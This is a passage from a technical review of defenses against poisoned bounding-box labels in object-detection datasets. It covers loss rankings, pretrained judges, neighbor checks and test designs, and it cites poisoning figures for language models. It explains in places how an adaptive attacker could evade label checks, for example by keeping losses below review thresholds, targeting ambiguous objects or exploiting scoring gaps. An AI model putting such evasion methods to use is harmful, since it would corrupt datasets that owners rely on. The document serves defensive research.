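The trusted data also has to resemble the suspect data. If a detector is trained on images from clear days in one city, its predictions will differ from many correct labels on images from rainy nights in another. The amount of data may matter less. Schubert and colleagues got useful results from a detector trained on only 1,556 images, although its training and test images came from the same dataset.

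Downloading a detector instead is easier but riskier, since this is how Shin and Liu and colleagues imagine their backdoors spreading. Fine-tuning on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Chan and colleagues took detectors with a backdoor from COCO and trained them further on clean Pascal VOC images. The insertion attack still succeeded more than 92 percent of the time and the deletion attack 51 to 63 percent, while the relabeling attack's success rate fell to between 14 and 18 percent. A backdoor in the auditing detector hides poison only if the suspect dataset uses the same trigger, so it wouldn't help an unrelated attacker. Using two detectors from different suppliers would reduce the risk further.

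### Pretrained judges

A vision-language model can check a box and its class without learning from the suspect labels. In *VDC*, the model answers questions about each image, and the program removes the image if too few of the answers fit the label. On CIFAR-10, with 9 percent of the images poisoned, *VDC* caught 99.9 percent of the poisoned images across six kinds of trigger and wrongly removed 2.75 percent of the clean ones. Attacks on models retrained on the remaining images succeeded 1.6 percent of the time on average, down from 98 percent.

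The trigger made almost no difference, since a dog with a small patch on it still looks like a dog. On a set of ten similar dog breeds, the method still caught 98.7 percent of the poisoned images, but the share of false flags rose to 4.1 percent.

For boxes, the closest equivalent is a relabeled object. A judge should reject a crop of a car labeled "person" whether or not the car has a trigger sticker on it. It should also reject a "person" box on empty asphalt, unless the trigger is a picture of a person, in which case it could reasonably accept the box.

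To find deleted boxes, a judge relies on a detector to propose the missing objects, as in AutoVDC. If that detector was trained on the suspect data, a backdoor can stop it from proposing the objects whose boxes the attacker deleted. A pretrained detector or one trained on trusted data avoids this problem.

The results with DINOv2 suggest that the neighbor check from Sieberichs and colleagues could also work on relabeled boxes, unless the triggered objects look so alike that they are each other's neighbors and share the same wrong class.

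### Loss that falls unusually fast

Some defenses for classifiers flag examples with a low loss instead of a high one. A trigger is often a simple pattern that always comes with the same label, so a network can learn it before it learns to tell a cat from a dog. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that poisoned examples often have a low loss early in training. It describes Anti-Backdoor Learning, which first isolates the examples with the lowest early losses and later trains the model to unlearn them.

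Correct labels on easy images also reach a low loss quickly. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) addresses this with *confusion training*, which adds a small set of trigger-free images with deliberately scrambled labels. These disrupt the normal link between an image's content and its class but leave the link between trigger and label intact. Most clean examples therefore keep a high loss, while the poisoned examples keep a low one. Repeating the process on the examples with the lowest loss further raises the proportion that are poisoned.

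In *VDC*'s tests, confusion training caught 98 percent of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images and wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of the clean ones. On a 100-class part of ImageNet, it caught only 81 percent on average, and none when the trigger was a slight warping of the image. On the mixture of poison and random errors, it found 47 percent of the bad labels, almost exactly the share that was poison. Confident learning may have found mostly the random errors, so a dataset owner concerned about both problems might need both methods.

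Applying the idea to detectors would mean recording the loss of each box during training and noting how soon it falls. How well this works probably depends on the corruption:

- **Inserted boxes** seem the best candidates. Every one surrounds the same pattern, and Chan and colleagues found that detectors learned this attack most reliably, at the lowest poison rate of the three.
- **Relabeled boxes** are less certain. The trigger has to override the features of a car, a dog or a bottle, which may take longer to learn. Large, clear objects with correct labels would also be among the first to reach a low loss.
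- **Deleted boxes** have no loss record of their own. Most of every image is background, where the loss falls quickly anyway. Chan and colleagues also observe that canceling an object's features is harder to learn than recognizing a trigger, so the loss in these regions might even fall slowly.

The method works better on visible, artificial triggers than on everyday ones. A detector may need many examples to learn that people with umbrellas overhead should have no box, and the loss on those examples might fall no faster than on ordinary ones. FLIP would defeat a simple version of the check that looks for low losses, because its changed labels ended training with higher losses than the correct ones.

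An owner who doesn't know the kind of attack would have to inspect both ends of the loss ranking, which doubles the review work. Grouping the low-loss boxes by appearance might reduce that work. Ordinary cars can be expected to have a low loss too, but a reviewer would quickly notice a hundred "person" boxes that all contain the same small pattern.

### Defenses that act outside the labels

Most published defenses for detectors do not examine the training labels. Detector Cleanse, from Chan and colleagues, examines the outputs of a detector in use. It blends 100 clean image patches into each predicted box, one at a time, and raises an alarm if the predicted classes stay suspiciously certain or become unusually uncertain. At a middle setting, it correctly classified 83 to 91 percent of test images as triggered or clean, depending on the attack. Other defenses inspect the finished model. *Towards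 Robust Object Detection* (Zhang, 2024) describes ODSCAN and Django, which search for a pattern that would set off a backdoor. It also proposes comparing the proposal stage with the classification stage, since a backdoor can make them disagree. The owner then resets the affected stage and fine-tunes the detector on a little clean data. ODPure, which Zeng and colleagues published in September 2026, works on the inputs. It makes many copies of each image damaged by blur, noise and similar effects, restores them with an image-generating model, and keeps the detections that appear in most of the restored copies. Against a relabeling attack on COCO, it raised mAP on triggered images from 0.4 to 52.0 percent and cut the attack's success rate to 1.5 percent. These defenses can work even when the annotations are correct, but none of them identifies the poisoned boxes, so training another detector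 on the same dataset can create the backdoor again.

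## Attackers who know the label check

An adaptive attacker wants boxes that stay below the threshold for review and still change what the final detector learns. These aims conflict because a box that contradicts the rest of the data teaches the detector something new but also looks suspicious. The stronger the conflict, the more protection a label check gives. Most of the evidence comes from models that classify text or predict a number, so conclusions about detectors must rest partly on what each score measures.

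### Data cleaning against adapted attacks

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied linear classifiers, which add up weighted features such as word counts to choose between two classes. The attacker could add poisoned examples equal to 3 percent of the clean training data. The defender then discarded the 5 percent of each class that looked most anomalous and trained on the rest. The study covered five measures of anomaly, including the training loss and the distance to an example's nearest neighbors.

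Despite the cleaning, test error rose from 3 to 24 percent on Enron, a set of emails for spam detection, and from 12 to 29 percent on IMDB, a set of film reviews. The defenses stopped every older attack the researchers tried, because those attacks weren't designed to evade them. How well the defenses appeared to work therefore depended on the attack. It also depended on the dataset, since one of the new attacks raised error from 1 to 8 percent on images of dogs and fish but hardly changed it on handwritten digits.

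The defenses failed because they compared each example with a dataset that already contained the poison. Similar poisoned examples made one another look normal. The loss defense trained its model on the poisoned data, so the poison affected which examples had a low loss. Koh and colleagues conclude that anomaly detectors suit errors that arise independently, such as natural noise, but not examples coordinated by an attacker.

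Any label check whose auditing detector trained on the suspect boxes has the same flaw, and the reversed loss ranking around a trigger is one result of it. The size of the damage is less likely to carry over to detectors, for several reasons:

- The attacker in these experiments chose both the features and the label of each new example, whereas a labeling contractor can change only labels. An attack that only flipped labels did much less damage.
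- The attacks rely on predicting the model that training will produce. This is feasible for a linear classifier, whose training has a single best solution. A detector can end up different each time it trains, and Koh and colleagues leave that case open.
- Nobody reviewed the data by hand. A poisoned email could have word counts that no real sentence would produce, while a "person" box on empty asphalt looks wrong to anyone who sees it.

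### When the attacker can only flip labels

In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) gave the attacker the same limits as a labeling contractor. Their attack chose the label flips that did the most damage to a linear classifier trained on 100 examples. Flipping 20 percent of the labels multiplied the error rate by 2.8 on medical data, 6 on handwritten digits and 4.5 on spam.

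Their defense gives each example the most common label among its nearest neighbors. It brought the error back to about its original level on the medical and spam data, and slightly above it on the digits. It worked because the most damaging flips were on examples far from the border between the classes, where almost all the neighbors had the other label. Without an attack, the defense made the classifier slightly worse, probably by changing some correct labels.

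This is encouraging for label checks, since the flips that did the most harm were also the easiest to see. But the attacker ignored the defense. Paudice and colleagues leave attackers who try to avoid detection and flips that work together to future work. The defender also had 100 trusted examples for choosing the number of neighbors.

### The price of staying hidden

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, measured the conflict between damage and concealment. They poisoned models that predict a number, such as a house price, and varied how much weight the attacker gave to each goal. More weight on concealment made the attack less damaging to an unprotected model but helped it get past defenses. At the stealthiest setting, most defenses left the model less accurate than it was with no defense, probably because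 they discarded good data.

The attacker can make up for weaker examples by using more of them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider this realistic when the data comes from many identical sensors, because one vulnerability gives access to all of them. Their attacker could edit the inputs as well as the labels, so the results may overstate what a labeling contractor could do.

Research on language models gives a rough idea of how much more data attackers must poison if they keep the labels correct. According to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), attacks with wrong labels can succeed 90 percent of the time after poisoning 0.145 percent of a dataset, while attacks with correct labels need 1.5 percent. Those figures come from separate studies, so the tenfold difference is only approximate.

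Altering ten times as many boxes takes little extra effort for a contractor who labels an entire dataset, but not for someone who contributes a few hundred images. Altering more images also raises the chance that a random audit will include an altered one.

*TraceGuard* (2026), a paper on filtering poisoned data, points out that a more advanced attacker can suppress a feature of the poison that a defense relies on. It therefore looks for properties that an attacker can't remove without substantially weakening the attack. For bounding boxes, the best candidate is disagreement with a detector that the attacker has not influenced.

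### Can a box with a low loss do harm?

An owner with a trusted auditing detector might hope that a poisoned box with a low loss under that detector is harmless, because training on it would change little.

The mathematics of cross-entropy partly supports this. If the detector gives the labeled class a probability *q*, one training step on the box pushes up its raw score for that class with a strength proportional to 1 − *q*. The table lists this strength as the pull, assuming that the final detector has reached the same state as the trusted one.

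| Probability of the attacker's label | Loss | Pull | Boxes needed to match one box in the last row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 32 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| 0.03 | 3.51 | 0.97 | 1 |

When a box's loss is low, its pull on training is about equal to that loss, so boxes with almost no loss under the trusted detector have almost no effect. Koh and colleagues similarly argue that poisoned examples can't change a linear classifier much if they must have a low loss under the current model.

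However, the pull can never exceed 1, while the loss keeps rising. A box with a loss of 2.30 has 93 percent of the pull of a box with a loss of 3.51, but it ranks lower on the reviewer's list. A poisoned box can escape review if its loss is lower than that of the correct boxes on small and half-hidden objects that fill the top of the list. If the reviewer has to stop at a loss of 2.5, only the last row of the table gets reviewed. Hiding from review therefore weakens the attack substantially only if the threshold is low, and a low threshold also flags many correct boxes.

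Attackers can give many weak boxes a large combined effect by coordinating their errors. Random errors pull in different directions and largely cancel out. If 10,000 boxes each have a pull of 0.1 in independent random directions, the total pull is about 10, compared with 1,000 if they all pull the same way.

This effect is limited, though, because correct boxes on similar objects counteract it. Training settles where the detector's probability for a label matches how often that label appears on those objects. If the trusted detector already gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.9 for some kind of object, any number of such boxes can raise it to at most 1, so the detector only becomes more certain of a label it already predicted.

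Small shifts have a similar limit. Halving a small shift cuts its regression loss to a quarter but its gradient only to a half. If an attacker moves every box 5 pixels to the right, a box 100 pixels wide still has an IoU of 0.90 with the original and would be hard to flag. A detector trained on these boxes would learn the same offset, but its predictions for such boxes would still pass the usual IoU threshold of 0.5.

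An attacker can hide the most poison where the trusted detector is unsure. Suppose honest annotators draw boxes around half of all distant figures, and the trusted detector gives each such figure a probability of 0.5. The loss is then 0.69 with or without a box. An attacker who removed all these boxes could push the newly trained detector's probability toward 0, although no single deletion would look worse than an honest omission.

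Doubtful cases made up about two thirds of the missing pedestrians in the KITTI re-annotation. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) count an error in their benchmark when the object has at least a 50% chance of being real, so even a careful reviewer might agree with the attacker's labels for many of these objects.

Such deletions do limited harm, though the harm might spread to slightly clearer objects. The owner could also notice the attack from the number of labels, without being able to prove that any particular box is wrong. If trusted annotators usually label 50 out of 100 doubtful figures, chance would rarely move the count by more than 10, so it is unlikely to explain a contractor labeling only 25.

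**Triggers.** The limit on the effect of weak boxes depends on correct examples counteracting them. If a trigger appears only in poisoned images, no correct examples counteract the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, so even small effects can add up.

The four backdoor attacks in *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) show that an attacker can corrupt an image classifier while leaving every training label correct. The attacker added a trigger to 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded 90 to 94 percent of the time.

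Those attackers edited images. An attacker who can edit only labels has to contradict the trusted detector to teach a new detector a rule about clearly visible objects. For example, the attacker might delete the boxes of pedestrians in full view who hold umbrellas. These deletions have a high loss whether or not the umbrella is a trigger.

Against a trusted auditing detector, an attacker who can change only labels is therefore limited to altering labels on ambiguous objects, keeping losses just below the review threshold, or exploiting gaps in the scoring rules, such as ObjectLab's failure to detect inserted boxes. The detector gives much less protection against an attacker who can also edit images.

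### Does keeping the check secret help?

An attacker who doesn't know the auditing detector has to guess which boxes it will flag. Koh and colleagues tested wrong guesses by changing how the defender trained the classifier. In one test the defender made a single pass through the data instead of finding the exact best solution, and in another it used a different loss function. The attacks remained effective against the other defenses, but the loss defense now prevented much of the damage, so checks based on loss may benefit most from secrecy.

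Keeping the choice of defense secret did not protect the regression models that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attacked. They designed their attack against a model with no defense, and it still got past several defenses. The attacker did know the training data and the type of model, which an outsider might not.

An attacker can guess more when scores agree closely between models. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained the same network 40 times on CIFAR-10 and compared measures of how difficult each image was, including its average loss during training. The measures agreed strongly overall, and a single underlying factor explained about 85 percent of the variation. An attacker's own model should therefore give a good idea of how difficult each box is.

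The exact ranking was much less predictable. When the researchers averaged the scores over five training runs and then over five others, the typical image's rank shifted by 3 to 10 percent of the dataset, depending on the measure, or 1,500 to 5,000 places among 50,000 images. Scores generally varied more for hard images than for easy ones. Changing the type of network caused further differences, and Kwok and colleagues found that most images had scores that depended on the model. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) also reports closer agreement between similar networks than between dissimilar ones.

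These results are for whole images, and the scores of small boxes may agree less. The neighbor check on KITTI suggests this, since its five embedding networks found partly different errors.

Secrecy therefore forces the attacker to leave a margin below the expected threshold, which makes each poisoned box weaker. The owner's gain depends on how flagged boxes are handled. Suppose an attacker places 1,000 poisoned boxes and each has an independent 5 percent chance of being flagged because of a wrong guess. If a program removes the flagged boxes, about 950 remain and the attack loses little of its effect. But at least one box is almost certain to be flagged, and a reviewer who recognizes even one as poisoned could uncover the attack.

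An attack may be difficult to recognize even if the check flags every box the attacker corrupted. If an attacker corrupts 50 boxes in a dataset of a million and the check flags 5 percent of the dataset, those 50 would be among about 50,000 flagged boxes. A reviewer with time for 9,500 of the flagged boxes would see around ten of the attacker's, and might take them for ordinary mistakes.

The method behind a label check is usually public, and so are many pretrained detectors, but the dataset owner can hide the weights of a detector trained in-house and choose the trusted examples after the labels arrive. A contractor who delivers in batches and sees which boxes come back for correction will still learn something about the check.

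SAGE relies on both kinds of secret. It compares each training image with a few images that an expert has verified, usually 20 clean and 2 poisoned. On CIFAR-10, it faced three attacks without triggers that altered images but left the labels correct. It found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in every setting.

None of those attacks were designed to evade SAGE. Han and colleagues argue that an attacker can't calculate the similarities between images without the weights of the network that compares them, and that even an attacker with the weights wouldn't know which images the expert will verify. They make no claim about an attacker who knows the verified images in advance. They also acknowledge that secrecy would not stop an attacker from making the poisoned images less alike, although this would weaken each one. They leave experiments on all of these attacks to future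 work.

The trusted examples can be a weak point. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which one poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made a detector of poisoned images perform worse than random selection. An owner who relies on trusted boxes should therefore check them especially carefully, even if no outsider knows which boxes they are.

### What an adequate test would measure

A security test of a label check should give the attacker access to the check and measure how well the attack still works. Recall alone can be misleading. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026), a study of spoken commands, describes filtering that removed 99 percent of the poison but left 54 poisoned examples. In that study, a few dozen were enough to make the attack's success rate rise sharply.

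Removing only some of the poisoned images can also weaken an attack. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but attack success fell from 30 to 10 percent. With 20 trials, that is a drop from six successes to two, which could easily be chance. Measuring how much of an attack survives requires retraining the model enough times to rule out chance.

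*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) studies models that learn from images and captions. It removes the 10 percent of examples with the most suspicious scores, retrains the model from scratch on the rest, and then measures how well the attack still works.

For boxes, the test should also state a review budget. With a million boxes and a budget of 1 percent, reviewers would check 10,000 flags, which takes about 106 hours at 38 seconds each. The researchers would repair the errors that reviewers recognized, train the final detector, and measure both attack success and mAP against clean labels. They would need several runs:

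| Run | What the attacker knows | What the run measures |
|---|---|---|
| No poison, with the check | Not applicable | Harm done by false flags and bad repairs |
| Poison, no check | Not applicable | Full strength of the attack |
| Poison, random review with the same budget | That the review is random | Whether the score adds anything |
| Ordinary poison, with the check | Nothing about the check | Protection against a careless attacker |
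| Adapted poison, with the check | The method, but not the detector's weights or the trusted boxes | Protection with secrecy |
| Adapted poison, with the check | Everything, including the budget | Protection without secrecy |

The difference between the last two runs would show how much it helps to keep the check secret. Researchers should also vary the poison rate, because an attacker who has to hide will probably poison more boxes. For a deletion attack, they should compare the share of triggered objects that the final detector misses with the share that a clean detector misses, since some objects are hard to find even without an attack.

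Testing a defense on a single dataset isn't enough. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran about 3,000 experiments on defenses against backdoors in image classifiers. On ImageNet, only Metasift, which filters data before training, reduced attack success to nearly zero while keeping accuracy reasonably high. On CIFAR-100, a smaller dataset, Metasift stopped a stealthier attack only by reducing accuracy to single digits.

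Abad and colleagues also surveyed 183 publications on backdoor defenses. About 58 percent considered an adaptive attacker. Less than 5 percent of the defenses worked before training, even counting those that combined several stages, so the kind of defense that most resembles a label check has received little attention.

A few recent studies include adaptive tests of related defenses. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tested a filter for text summarization data that looks for examples with unusual influence on the model. When the researchers spread the poisoned examples evenly over the range of influence, the filter's recall fell from 90.4 to 73.8 percent. A separate test of the finished models still identified every poisoned model, which suggests that owners should not rely on a data check alone. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) reports that its method resists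 adaptive attacks on object detectors, but the method looks for triggers in images while the detector is in use and doesn't examine training labels.

No label check for boxes seems to have been tested this way. The tests by Schubert and colleagues and by Tkachenko and colleagues, like those of CLOD, the neighbor check and AutoVDC, used natural errors or injected errors that were not designed as attacks. Dey and Islam came closer by retraining image classifiers after filtering, but their simulated attacker had not adapted the poison to the checks, so even those results may be too favorable.
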